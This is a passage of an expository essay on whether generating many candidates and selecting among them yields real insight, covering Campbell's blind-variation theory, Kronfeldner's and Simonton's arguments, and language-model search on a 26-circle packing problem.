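# When Generating Many Candidates and Selecting Among Them Produces Real Insight

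## Generating, selecting and what would count as insight

Generate-and-test is a method of discovery in which something produces many candidates, a test scores them, and only the best survive. Natural selection works this way, and inventors often use the method deliberately. Since the early 2020s, engineers have also used language models, the programs behind chatbots, as an easy source of candidates for problems in mathematics, programming and science. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge comes from some version of this process, and philosophers and psychologists have disputed the claim ever since. AI has given the dispute practical importance, because a search through thousands of candidates may find a discovery or only something that happens to score well.

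### A search for 26 circles

In one packing problem, the goal is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square with sides of length 1, so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple first attempt is five rows of five equal circles, each with a radius of 0.1. Their radii sum to 2.5, and a small circle of radius 0.041 fits into one of the gaps, for a total of 2.541. Better arrangements mix the sizes and look less regular, and no known formula gives the best one.

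Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave this problem to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google. They prompted it to write a program that returns the centres and radii of the 26 circles. A computer ran the program for up to five minutes to produce 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. A short script then checked all 325 pairs of circles and rejected the packing if any two centres were closer together than the sum of the two radii, or if any circle crossed a side of the square. A valid packing's score was the sum of its radii. The researchers sampled 2,000 programs, and the best packing they found with $20 of computing scored 2.632, slightly below the record of about 2.636.

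In this search, the language model is the generator, which produces candidates; in other searches, the generator might be a mutating genome or a person thinking. The script is the judge, which scores them. The selector is the whole procedure for deciding what to keep, here "run the script on everything and keep the highest valid sum". The target is what people really want, here a true packing with the largest possible sum. The judge matches the target unusually closely in this problem because the script is almost an exact checker, a judge that accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one. The script can confirm that a packing is valid, but it can't determine whether a better one exists.

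The 2,000 programs differ even though the prompt is always the same. A language model builds text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature setting, 0.8 in this experiment, controls how often it draws less likely tokens. A single unlikely token early on can change the plan for the rest of the program, for example to a hexagonal starting pattern instead of a random one.

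Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates independently and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Verifier-guided search works in rounds, using scored candidates to shape the next ones. Gideoni and colleagues also ran a simple version of verifier-guided search. The model wrote 20 programs, and the researchers picked three at random from those that had run successfully and pasted them, with their scores, into the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds they started afresh.

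### Campbell's schema

Campbell's 1960 account has three parts: a way of producing variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way of preserving and reproducing the selected variations. In evolution, these are mutation and recombination, survival, and inheritance. In the circle search, they are the model's random draws, the script that keeps the highest sum, and a file on disk.

In his last essay, published posthumously in the journal Evolution and Cognition (1997), Campbell again argued that variation and selection is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". He included abilities that look nothing like trial and error, such as eyesight, which lets an animal find a path without bumping into things. He regarded such shortcuts as products of earlier variation and selection, and he thought that each one still contains a trial-and-error process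 of its own. Some of the circle programs similarly nest one search inside another, because they contain an optimisation routine that tries one arrangement after another and returns the best it finds.

Campbell argued that an advance made by wise anticipation alone only draws on wisdom we already had. A real gain must therefore go beyond what anyone could foresee, where the attempts that succeed are no better informed than those that fail. Whether an attempt succeeds there depends on what the world turns out to be like. Campbell called such attempts "blind". *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) distinguishes three meanings of the word, and much of the later dispute is about which of them his argument needs.

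The idea predates 1960. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, recounts that Campbell drew on the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, among others. Bain set out a selection theory of thought in a book published in 1855, four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

A claim about every gain in knowledge can seem true by definition. If "new knowledge" means knowledge that nobody could foresee, then foresight did not produce it. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, grants that Campbell sometimes worded the theory as a tautology, but thinks the bolder version could turn out false. One can imagine a world in which knowledge arrives by prayer, or one in which a passive mind takes in knowledge directly from experience. In ordinary life, too, one thing can be made to fit another without selection.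 A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock, read the marks the lock leaves on the brass, and file the key to match, without trying and discarding a set of keys.

Bickhard and Campbell (2003) answer cases of this kind in *Variations in Variation and Selection*. They argue that a process that meets some standard does so by luck, through earlier guidance, or because selection acted on it. Luck is a poor explanation of anything that happens regularly. Guidance also needs an explanation, and the only candidates are luck and earlier selection. On this view, people originally found the locksmith's technique by trying things. This is a good reply, but it protects the universal claim by moving the selection into the past, so the claim no longer implies that selection produced the result in the case at hand. A language model that has learned from decades of writing about optimisation might produce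 a good packing mostly because of that guidance and hardly at all because of the 2,000 draws.

### Searching for what one does not know

The schema appeals partly because it seems to dissolve an old puzzle. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is, and how a searcher who stumbled on it would recognize it. Socrates restates the question as a dilemma. People have no need to search for what they already know, and they cannot search for what they do not know, since they do not know what to look for. Plato's solution was to suppose that the soul learned everything before birth, so that what people call learning is recollection.

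Generate-and-test can find a solution that the searcher could not foresee, as long as the searcher can recognise it. Cziko gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card who doesn't know which of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes is right. A wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next, but the cash machine shows immediately whether each guess is right. If the machine sets no limit on attempts, the thief is certain to succeed, after about 5,000 guesses on average. The circle problem gives more guidance, since a packing that scores 2.60 is a better place to start than one that scores 2.40.

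Being able to recognize a good candidate is not enough when there are too many to check. If each of the 78 numbers in a packing could take only 100 values, there would be 10^156 packings, more than any computer could ever try. The generator therefore has to propose candidates that are much better than random guesses.

The other difficulty is that somebody must supply the test. A few lines of code can check the circles, and the bank can check the card. Nobody can write a comparable script for a good theory of memory or a wise piece of advice, so searchers substitute a panel of reviewers, a set of sample questions, or a reward model, which is a trained model that scores candidates in place of human preference or correctness. In these cases, Meno's second question, how the searcher would recognize the thing they were looking for, remains just as hard.

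### Four tests of a real insight

Campbell himself came to stress that a belief's surviving selection proves little. In his 1997 essay, he points out that variation, selection and reproduction describe the Appalachian churches of his own relatives as well as they describe science, since some beliefs spread and others die out in both. He thought that to trust a belief, we need some reason to suppose that the thing it is about helped select it.

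A result needs more than a high score to count as a real insight. It must be correct by a standard independent of the judge, and it must be new and not foreseeable from what was known before. It must also hold beyond the cases the search used to select it.

A packing can fail on correctness even with a judge as good as the circle script. In a version of the task that alfredclwong (2025) describes on a personal blog, the script lets circles overlap by up to a billionth, to allow for rounding in computer arithmetic. A search could take a tight packing, enlarge every radius by half a billionth and gain 13 billionths in score, even though the circles would then overlap. This gain is tiny but spurious, and other judges have far larger loopholes.

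Novelty is easier to check. The website Packomania lists sums of radii for such packings, including 1.680058 for 11 circles. A language model that arrived at the same arrangement, whether by searching or by repeating something in its training data, would have produced a correct packing that was already known.

A result can be correct and new without being surprising. Suppose nobody has published a packing of 26 circles in a square with sides of length 2. Anyone could produce a good one by taking the record packing for a square with sides of length 1 and doubling all 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle). They would know in advance that the sum of the radii would be twice the record.

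Gideoni and colleagues measured a failure on the last test. They compared automated methods of designing scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of calls to a language model, for answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The searches picked the scaffolds that did best on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each. On the 2025 questions, the winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, while a plain majority vote over repeated answers, which was not a product of the searches, lost only about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain a drop for every method. But when the researchers ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, they also scored lower than they had during the search, which shows that the searches had selected them partly for lucky runs.

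These tests overlap with an older standard. Simonton defines a creative idea as one that is original, useful and surprising, which matches the US Patent Office's requirement that an invention be new, useful and nonobvious. His formula is c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is its usefulness, and v is how far the person already knew it would be useful, all on a scale from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. Because the terms multiply, any zero term makes the score zero, so the doubled packing, with v = 1, scores 0. However, u is the creator's own assessment, and the formula has no term for whether the idea stays useful outside the cases the creator looked at, so an overfitted scaffold could score well until someone ran it again.

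The record packing of 26 circles does well on correctness, novelty and surprise, but it is borderline on the remaining test, which is whether a result extends to cases nobody tried. A proof of a general theorem covers endless such cases. The packing's 78 numbers describe only one arrangement and give little help with 27 circles. The program that produced them might do better on this test if it also packs 27 or 40 circles well, but its score on 26 circles doesn't show whether it does.

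### The product and the understanding

Psychologists often use "insight" to mean understanding rather than a good result. Cziko's *The Development and Functioning of Thought* describes several tasks that Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920, gave his animals. In one, a chimpanzee could reach a hanging banana only by stacking boxes underneath it. Whether the chimpanzee understood what the boxes were for mattered more than the stack itself. Campbell included Köhler's chimpanzees in his scheme under visually supported thought, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he thought variation and selection operated at that level as at every other.

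Insight as a product is a good new idea, and the four tests apply to it. Insight as understanding is a person's grasp of why the idea works, which lets them say what would change if the problem changed. Either can occur without the other. The thief who hits on the right code has a correct answer but no understanding of it, while a student who finally sees why a textbook proof works gains understanding without producing anything new.

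The circle problem has a little of both. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program for verifier-guided search, comes with a prompt for this task, which Gideoni and colleagues reprint. The prompt includes a warning that a purely hexagonal pattern may fail because of edge effects, and a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones towards the sides. Whoever wrote it had already thought about why good packings look as they do, so if the search sets a record, the program will have found the 78 numbers, but some of the understanding will have come from that person.

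Three questions remain about any result of this kind. When does generating many candidates and selecting among them produce a real insight? Should the credit go to the generator that proposed it, the selector that picked it, or the people who posed the problem, wrote the hints and built the judge? And when has the search met the judge's criteria without getting closer to the target?

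## Is new thinking blind? The dispute over variation

Campbell called new attempts "blind", and critics have objected ever since that scientists and inventors usually have a rough idea of where they are going. Much of the dispute comes from the word "blind". Kronfeldner separates its three meanings and concludes that people disagree about much less than they think.

### Random, undirected and unjustified

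The thief with a stolen bank card and 10,000 possible codes illustrates all three meanings. If he draws four digits from a hat each time, his guesses are random, because every code is equally likely. If he starts at 0000 and works upwards, the order isn't random, but what makes a code right has no influence on it, so his guesses are undirected. If he knows that many people choose a year of birth and so begins with 1950 to 2009, his guesses are directed, because a fact that makes those codes more likely to be right also makes him try them sooner. They are still unjustified, because he can't tell whether 1987 is right until he tries it.

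Biologists mean "undirected" when they call mutation random. Some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light and certain chemicals raise the rate, so mutations are far from equally likely. What matters is the reason one mutation is more likely than another. Kronfeldner uses a definition that the philosopher Elliott Sober published in 1992. Take two versions of a gene, A and a, with fitness w(A) and w(a). Write P(A→a) for the probability that A mutates into a, and P(a→A) for the reverse. Mutation towards a is directed if both of these hold:

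1. P(A→a) > P(a→A), and
2. this is so *because* w(a) > w(A).

Suppose a bacterial gene has two forms, A and a, and form a protects the bacterium against a virus. Form A mutates into form a once in 100,000 copies, and form a mutates back once in a million. The useful change is then ten times as likely as the harmful one, which satisfies the first condition. But if the rates are the same in a dish without the virus, where the protection is worthless, then usefulness does not explain the difference, and the mutation is biased but undirected.

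In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether contact with a virus causes bacteria to become resistant to it. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, exposed them to the virus and counted the resistant survivors. If contact had caused the resistance, all the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. Most had few or none, but some had a great many because a resistant mutant had arisen in them before the exposure and multiplied.

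The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called variation and selection "decoupled" when the factors that select a variant have no influence on its production. Coupling comes in degrees. The theory of the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck is at the top of the scale, because in it the environment gives organisms the features they need and selection is unnecessary. "Undirected" describes only the bottom of the scale, where there is no coupling, while "unjustified" describes everything below the top. The thief with his birth years is somewhere in between, so he is blind if the word means "unjustified" but not if it means "undirected". Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how a scientist reached an idea and still disagree about whether it was blind.

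Campbell added to the confusion in 1960 when he wrote that correct trials must be no more likely than specific incorrect ones, which comes close to requiring equal odds. Kronfeldner points out that mutation itself would fail this requirement. In 1974, Campbell proposed replacing "blind" with "unjustified", but the word never caught on. Simonton suspects that it was too cumbersome.

### Why nobody can foresee a real gain

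The argument for blindness is strongest when "blind" means "unjustified". The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that nobody can anticipate an unknown solution "otherwise than by a fortunate accident". Campbell similarly argued that foresight draws only on what we already know.

If a chemist thinks of a new way to make a drug but does not yet know that it will work, the idea could be wrong. Anyone who starts with such ideas and regularly ends up with right ones must have some way to reject the wrong ones. Every real gain in knowledge therefore depends partly on selection.

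This argument does not depend on psychology, and it applies to a genius as much as to anyone else. Kronfeldner infers that an all-knowing God could not be creative, because such a God would have no errors to weed out. Data do not come with a hypothesis attached, so somebody has to think of one, and it may turn out to be false. Popper mocked the opposing view, that experience stamps knowledge directly on the mind without any guessing, as the bucket theory of the mind, and compared it to Lamarck's theory of evolution.

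Cziko argues that foresight is so limited because new things usually come from combining old ones, and combinations have properties that their parts lack. Sodium reacts violently with water, and chlorine is a deadly gas, but together they make table salt. Chemists can predict this today only because earlier chemists combined such substances and observed the results.

The argument proves that selection must supply some information, but not how much. Finding one code among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. A thief with no list must get all of that from the machine, while a thief who knows that the right code is on a list of ten already has about ten bits and needs only 3.3 more. The argument applies to both thieves, since both make unjustified guesses. Its critics think that in human discovery the list is usually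 short.

### Kekulé's ring

The philosopher Paul Thagard, the psychologist Robert Sternberg and the computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta have all made this criticism, and Kronfeldner develops it. Thinking about a problem brings only some of a person's knowledge to mind. That knowledge guides the search, so the person mostly produces good guesses, and wildly irrelevant ideas never come up.

Her example is August Kekulé, the German chemist who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists knew that benzene contains six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, and Kekulé had helped establish that each carbon atom forms four bonds. An open chain of six carbons with single bonds between them holds 14 hydrogens, eight more than benzene has. Joining the ends of the chain accounts for two of the missing hydrogens, and three double bonds account for the other six.

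Kekulé judged the ring using the same knowledge that had led him to it. This is coupling, because some of the factors that selected the hypothesis had also helped to produce it. By the biologists' definition, his variation was therefore directed.

Kekulé later claimed that the idea of benzene's ring had come to him as he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. Even if the story is true, the dream does not make the idea undirected, since a man with no interest in benzene could have had the same dream without thinking of a molecule. Kronfeldner accepts that coincidental factors matter, and she defines them as anything that was not part of the knowledge defining the problem. She thinks they help explain why discoveries feel sudden and surprising. Defenders of Campbell accept all this too, but they call the coincidence blind variation, while their critics call it an accident that happened to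 a well-prepared mind.

One case doesn't establish how thinking works in general, and Simonton raised the same objection when Dasgupta offered three. Kronfeldner therefore turns to broader evidence. Howard Gardner's studies of famous creators found that they usually spent about ten years learning their field before a breakthrough. Experts also outperform novices on problems that call for some creativity. This evidence is limited, because the experts' advantage could come from selecting ideas rather than generating them. An expert might produce the same mixture of ideas as a novice and simply reject the bad ones faster.

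Research on how one thought leads to another bears more directly on the generator. Simonton has cited "spreading activation", in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall, as a blind process. Jonathan Schooler and Sonya Dougal answered that its course depends on where it starts and on how the person's knowledge is organised. Computer models also depend on knowledge. According to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, even EURISKO, a discovery program meant to be general, needed a good deal of specialist knowledge to keep it from producing masses of nonsense.

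Accidental discoveries look like the best cases for Campbell. Alexander Fleming was not searching for penicillin when mould contaminated one of his dishes. Kronfeldner replies that what Fleming already knew made him more likely to see the mould as useful, so his hypothesis was directed too. She admits that this reply works only if recognising the mould's value was part of forming the hypothesis. If recognising its value was part of selecting the hypothesis, the accident supplied the candidate, Fleming used his knowledge to select it, and the case fits Campbell's account rather well.

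Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, finds the same coupling in whole scientific communities. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and it succeeded partly because it was so useful there. Other scientists could take up the idea because they shared much of the knowledge that had produced it. Genetic mutation has no such link, since the molecular events that alter a gene have nothing to do with what helps the animal survive. Heintz also doubts that a mind would have evolved to search blindly, because it would fail an enormous number of times and an animal facing a predator has to decide fast.

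Campbell knew about this difficulty and gave his best answer to it when discussing the Logic Theorist, an early computer program that proved theorems in logic. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post, quotes the relevant passages. One of the program's rules was to keep any step that made an expression more similar to the desired result and discard any that made it less similar. The rule shortened the search greatly but made the program miss roundabout proofs that begin by moving away from the goal. Campbell called such rules partial truths that somebody had already discovered. He argued that they can narrow a search, but that anything really new must come from "a blind generation of alternatives" in the space that remains.

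Defenders who argue this way concede that most of the search is guided and claim only that the rest is blind. But they haven't shown that even the rest is undirected, since Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry may have guided him all the way to the ring. Defenders have also traced such good guesses back to earlier rounds of selection. This explains where the guidance came from, but the final guess is still just as directed.

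### Falling back on "unjustified"

A simpler defence is that "blind" never meant more than "unjustified". A directed guess can still be wrong, so the critics' evidence does not refute the claim. Kronfeldner agrees that this version is true but objects that almost nothing follows from it. It rules out perfect foresight and a mind that passively copies the world, but nobody in the present debate believes in either, so it amounts to the observation that people make mistakes. The claim that ideas arise without any direction would have been informative, but she thinks it is false.

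Simonton's 2022 review lists nineteen kinds of process that could supply blind variations, among them analogy, daydreaming, tinkering and searching a grid square by square. He considers it a strength that the theory is not committed to any of them, though she considers it a weakness. A theory that fits all nineteen cannot explain why a person used one and not another, or why it worked. Simonton has also changed his mind about what the theory needs. In 2005 he dropped its Darwinian foundations, and in 2022 he called his earlier equation of "blind" with "random" a departure from Campbell.

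Kronfeldner's verdict is slightly too harsh, because Simonton does draw testable predictions from the unjustified version. People should produce more ideas than they use, and the quality of their ideas should rise and fall unpredictably as they work, so that they sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Simonton finds both patterns in Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica*, though the psychologist Liane Gabora objects to treating successive drafts as rival candidates. He accepts that one painting cannot confirm a general theory and calls for a large, representative sample of creative episodes. He writes that the theory would be false as a general account if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

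Critics of blindness would also expect wasted ideas, since anyone who guesses well but imperfectly will discard some guesses. The order in which ideas come is better evidence. Suppose that half of all cardholders use a birth year from a thief's list of 60 as their PIN. A thief who tries those years first has a 50% chance of success within 60 attempts, whereas one who starts at a random number and works upwards has a 0.6% chance. Good candidates clustered near the start of a search therefore suggest that the generator had some direction, while an even scatter suggests that it had little to go on. Researchers could measure this in scientists' notebooks, and the answer might well differ from one problem to the next.

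### Shuffling below consciousness

Another defence is bolder and easier to test. On this view, conscious thinking has direction, but undirected variation occurs unconsciously, where nobody can observe it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested in 1908 that conscious work on a problem picks out promising elements, which the unconscious mind then combines blindly until a good combination reaches awareness. He admitted that he had no evidence for this. Simonton revived the idea in 1988 as his "chance-configuration theory", in which many combinations are possible, each with a low but similar probability.

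The theory offers an explanation for why people who get stuck on a problem sometimes take a break and then suddenly see the answer. Psychologists call the break "incubation". If the unconscious mind tries out combinations throughout the break, a longer break should give it more chances to hit on a good one.

Colleen Seifert and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments published in 1995. Kronfeldner reports that changing the length of the break did not by itself affect the chance of an insight. That chance rose considerably only when the person had reached an impasse before the break and then came across a relevant clue during it. In the group's explanation, which they call "opportunistic assimilation", getting stuck leaves the problem open in memory, in a form that makes a person quick to notice anything that would fill the gap.

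Kronfeldner acknowledges that the results do not prove that no unconscious shuffling takes place. A defender of the theory could argue that the clue just gives the mind a new element to shuffle. But the theory predicted that time would matter, and did not predict that clues and impasses would matter so much. If the clue explains when the insight comes, there is little left for unconscious shuffling to explain.

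In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together using objects in the room. According to Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), they came up with as many as seven ideas, four of which worked. The most inventive was to tie a pair of pliers to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people needed a hint from the experimenter to think of this, and experience with ordinary pendulums did not make them more likely to find it, so knowledge alone was not enough. The hint had to reach someone already stuck on the problem, as one would expect from opportunistic assimilation.

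### A formula for creativity

Simonton's 2013 paper tries to settle the dispute by defining its terms. He blames both sides for arguing for half a century without fixing what "creative" and "blind" mean. His creativity score is the one already described, c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), built from an idea's initial probability p, its usefulness u and the person's prior knowledge v of that usefulness. To this he adds a score for sightedness, the opposite of blindness:

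s = p × u × v

An idea is highly sighted when it is useful, comes to mind at once, and is already known to work. The earlier example, with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, scores 0.405 for creativity but only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 for sightedness. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula has p = u = v = 1, so scores 1 for sightedness and 0 for creativity.

A fully foreseen idea, such as the doubled packing, scores zero for creativity however original and useful it is, and no experiment could show otherwise. More generally, for any values of p, u and v from 0 to 1, the square root of the creativity score c plus the square root of the sightedness score s cannot exceed 1. An idea with a sightedness of 0.25 can therefore score at most 0.25 for creativity, and one with a sightedness of 0.81 can score at most 0.01. Simonton concludes that creative ideas must be largely blind,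 but the algebra would give the same limits if p, u and v described anything else.

He anticipated this objection and offered several replies. One was to remove v from both formulas, in case it had biased the result. Creativity becomes (1 − p) × u and sightedness becomes p × u, and the two are still opposed. This is to be expected because the two scores now add up to u, so among equally useful ideas any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

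He also denied that the thesis is an empty tautology like "all bachelors are unmarried men." He argued that a graph of creativity against sightedness should form a rough triangle, with sighted ideas all scoring low and blind ones ranging from worthless to brilliant. His later review shows such a triangle for 10,000 hypothetical ideas, but a computer generated their values of p, u and v, so the graph shows the shape of the formulas and contains no evidence about people.

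A related prediction is that highly creative ideas are rare, because an idea needs high values on all three factors. If the factors were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 3% of ideas would score above 0.5. The prediction could be wrong about real ideas, but testing it would require measuring each factor separately. Even if good ideas did prove scarce, that would not show that blindness was the cause.

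So the definitions do assume the thesis if "blind" means "unjustified". This is even clearer in the 2022 version, where Simonton measures blindness by v alone, so (1 − v) is both the degree of blindness and one of the three ingredients of creativity. He grants that the thesis now "seems like a tautological proposition", but argues that its scientific value lies in what it predicts, such as wasted ideas and backtracking.

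In one of Simonton's examples, two inventors independently designed the Pelton wheel, a type of water wheel. One adapted an earlier invention, while the other came to the idea through a lucky accident that surprised him, and only the second applied for a patent. The wheels were identical, and Simonton treats them as equally original and useful, but the second inventor's idea gets a higher creativity score because v was lower for him. The score describes how an idea arose in one person's head. It doesn't measure whether the wheel was foreseeable from what engineers already knew, which is what matters for a real insight.

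Simonton and Kronfeldner also disagree about whether blindness comes in degrees. Kronfeldner says it does not, because "undirected" means no coupling at all. Simonton replies that even literal blindness comes in degrees, since a person with 20/200 vision is legally blind and one with 20/150 vision sees a little better. He then restates Sober's definition in his own terms, using v for whether the organism "knows" the fitness of a mutation in advance.

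This translation misses success that shaped a generator without anyone noticing, because the sightedness score measures only what the generator's owner knows about a candidate. Simonton imagines a woman who always calls heads when someone flips a coin, and who does not know that the coin is loaded in favour of heads. Her v is 0, so her calls are blind, which seems right. But suppose she acquired the habit over a thousand earlier flips of the same coin, because heads kept winning, and she never noticed the pattern. Her v and her sightedness are still 0, but by Sober's test her calls are now directed, since the loading that makes heads win is also the reason she calls it.

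### The equal-odds rule

From 1985 onwards, Simonton studied whether creative people succeed more often as they learn more, as one might expect if knowledge steers them towards good ideas. He divided the number of hits each person produced by their total number of works. For scientists, a hit was a work that others cited heavily. He reported that this hit rate stays about the same throughout a career, even as knowledge accumulates, and he eventually named the pattern the equal-odds rule. Under this rule, a scientist with a hit rate of 10% should expect one hit from ten papers and three from thirty, and the papers she writes in her fifties should do no better, on average, than those she wrote in her thirties.

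Kronfeldner gives three reasons why a flat hit rate does not count against the critics of blindness. Citations measure how well a work succeeded, not how its author thought of it. Opportunistic assimilation could produce the same flat hit rate as unconscious shuffling. And the psychologist Michael Mumford has argued that when researchers pool data from many different settings, the total tends to look random even if the individual processes are not. Guesses could also be steadily improving while the hit rate stays constant, because experienced scientists may choose harder problems, and they compete for citations with colleagues who have been learning too.

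Later studies have also questioned the rule itself. Richard Hass and Robert Weisberg tested it on the careers of two major American songwriters in 2009, and Simonton lists their study and work by Aaron Kozbelt among several challenges to it. The disagreement is partly due to the name being used for several claims. *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, a laboratory study that Rex Jung and colleagues published in 2015, uses it for the finding that people who produce more ideas tend to produce more creative ones. This claim is much weaker, because it can hold even when more prolific people have a lower hit rate. For example, someone with 15 good ideas out of 200 has more good ideas than someone with 10 out of 100, but a hit rate of 7.5% rather than 10%.

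Another ambiguity is whether everyone shares the same hit rate. The usual version, the "equal odds baseline", allows some people to have higher rates than others. In *Strict Equal Odds* (2021), Boris Forthmann and three colleagues calculated how much variation would remain if the rate were the same for everyone, and built a test that compares this with the variation in real data. If every scientist had a hit rate of 10%, those with 100 papers would average ten hits, and chance alone would put about two-thirds of them between seven and thirteen. A much wider spread would mean that some scientists are better at producing hits than others.

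People can differ in this way even if chance plays a large part in each attempt. Forthmann, Weiss and Goecke, in *A cognitive interpretation is not at odds with equal odds* (2025), studied creative thinking in two samples, of 462 and 331 people, to find out whether a chance model leaves room for cognitive ability to explain why some people do better. As the title indicates, they think it does. A skilled archer can hit the target more often than a poor one even if each archer's hit rate stays constant however many arrows they shoot.

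Simonton no longer regards the rule as a test of Campbell's theory. Campbell wrote about single thoughts, whereas a published paper contains many ideas that its author has already selected, and other people decide whether it is a hit. A constant hit rate for papers would reveal little about the thoughts behind them, and Simonton now says Campbell's argument never implied such a rate. This change of position is sensible, but it removes the theory's most precise numerical prediction.

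### What kind of variation is a language-model sample?

Kronfeldner's distinctions apply to the 2,000 programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the 26-circle problem. The programs were not random in the sense of all strings of text being equally likely, because a model that produced text that way would almost never write a program.

The programs were not undirected either. The Luria and Delbrück experiment suggests a way to check this, which is to change what counts as success and see whether the candidates change too. If the prompt had asked for 26 equal circles, or for circles in a triangle, the model would have written different programs. The prompt already contained the criterion that the script would later apply, and this influenced what the model wrote, so variation and selection were clearly coupled. What the model had learned about geometry and optimisation also guided it, much as Kekulé's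 knowledge of chemistry guided him.

This guidance remains even though tokens are drawn at random. The random numbers have no connection to what makes a good packing, but the token probabilities already favour sensible code. A higher temperature would weaken the guidance without removing it.

The programs were still unjustified, because nobody knew which one would reach 2.632 until the script checked them. Some did not run successfully, and the valid packings differed in their sums. The model's probabilities could not identify the best program, because they measure how likely the model is to write a program, not how large the circles will be. In Simonton's notation, they are closer to p than to v.

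A language model is therefore like the thief who starts with birth years, or the woman who learned to call heads. Past success has shaped its guesses, but each guess still needs a test. How much the test contributes depends on how good the guesses already were. The script's selection would have contributed little to the improvement if one program in three had come close to the record, but most of it if only one in 2,000 had.

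## Where a generator's good guesses come from

Campbell thought that a generator guesses well because earlier trial and error guides it. He arranged the kinds of trial and error in a nested hierarchy, which Kronfeldner summarises. At the lowest level, an animal finds its way by bumping into things. At the next, eyesight lets it avoid most collisions. At a higher level, a person can try out a route in thought before taking a step. Campbell called the higher levels "vicarious" because each one replaces a slower or more dangerous test.

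Every level inherits what the levels below it selected. Eyes work because natural selection eliminated animals whose eyes misled them. A hiker planning a route relies on those eyes and on memories of which paths were dead ends. The hiker's first guess is much better than chance only because earlier failures ruled out many worse ones. On Campbell's view, the guess can be as well guided as the critics say it is, provided that the search at some lower level was blind.

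### Half a wing

Stein and Lipton (1989) developed this idea into a detailed defence in *Where Guesses Come From*. They accept that scientists' guesses look guided, since an astronomer's new hypothesis is usually about things like asteroids and hardly ever about an unrelated subject. But they point out that biology once faced a similar puzzle, because a wing depends on many genes and no single mutation could produce one. Biologists solved it with preadaptation, in which a structure evolves for one use and later serves another. Half a wing can't lift a bird, but it might have helped the bird's ancestors trap insects, and later mutations could then build on it.

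Stein and Lipton argue that heuristics play the same role in thought as the half-wing does in evolution. By a heuristic they mean anything that restricts which hypotheses a person comes up with. Some heuristics are general, such as the rule that a hypothesis should be testable. Others belong to one field, such as a preference for theories that change the old one as little as the data allow. Scientists also copy what the historian Thomas Kuhn called exemplars, which are model solutions that a field applies to new problems. A heuristic makes some ideas possible and prevents others, just as a half-wing makes a wing possible but prevents an arm from growing in the same place.

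A chemist may have chosen one heuristic with the help of an earlier one, but that chain must begin with either a blind guess or something innate. Defenders of Campbell could reply that natural selection, which is blind, produced the innate heuristics. Stein and Lipton reject this reply because it would make the theory true even of creatures born with every belief they would ever have. They argue instead that most heuristics are learned, since heuristics differ from field to field and change much faster than genes do. When a field's exemplars stop working, scientists must look for new ones without guidance from the old ones.

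To explain why nobody notices this blindness, they borrow a confidence trick from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A swindler tells half the gamblers on a list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose, then writes again only to those who got the correct prediction. If the list starts with 3,200 names, 100 people will see five correct predictions in a row without knowing about the wrong ones. Scientists similarly forget their failed guesses, and may later invent a rational route to the one that worked.

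Kronfeldner replies that this defence confuses coupling between variation and selection with the effect of past selection on which variants can appear now, as with the half-wing. The trees that giraffes feed on help to select among giraffes, but they don't influence which mutations occur, and they need not be a product of the giraffes' own evolution. A scientist's knowledge is like both the half-wing and the trees, because earlier rounds of testing produced it, and it now suggests the next hypothesis and helps to judge it. Past selection explains why the scientist has this knowledge, but explaining how it steers the next guess requires coupling.

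Her reply doesn't refute Stein and Lipton's claim about history, but the claim needs a qualification, because a learned heuristic need not come from the learner's own trial and error. Chemistry students get most of their heuristics from teachers and textbooks, and any blind trial and error behind them may have happened in someone else's laboratory a century ago.

### How training stores selection

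Language models get most of their guidance in this second-hand way. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer runs the model on passages from an enormous collection of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The computer then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

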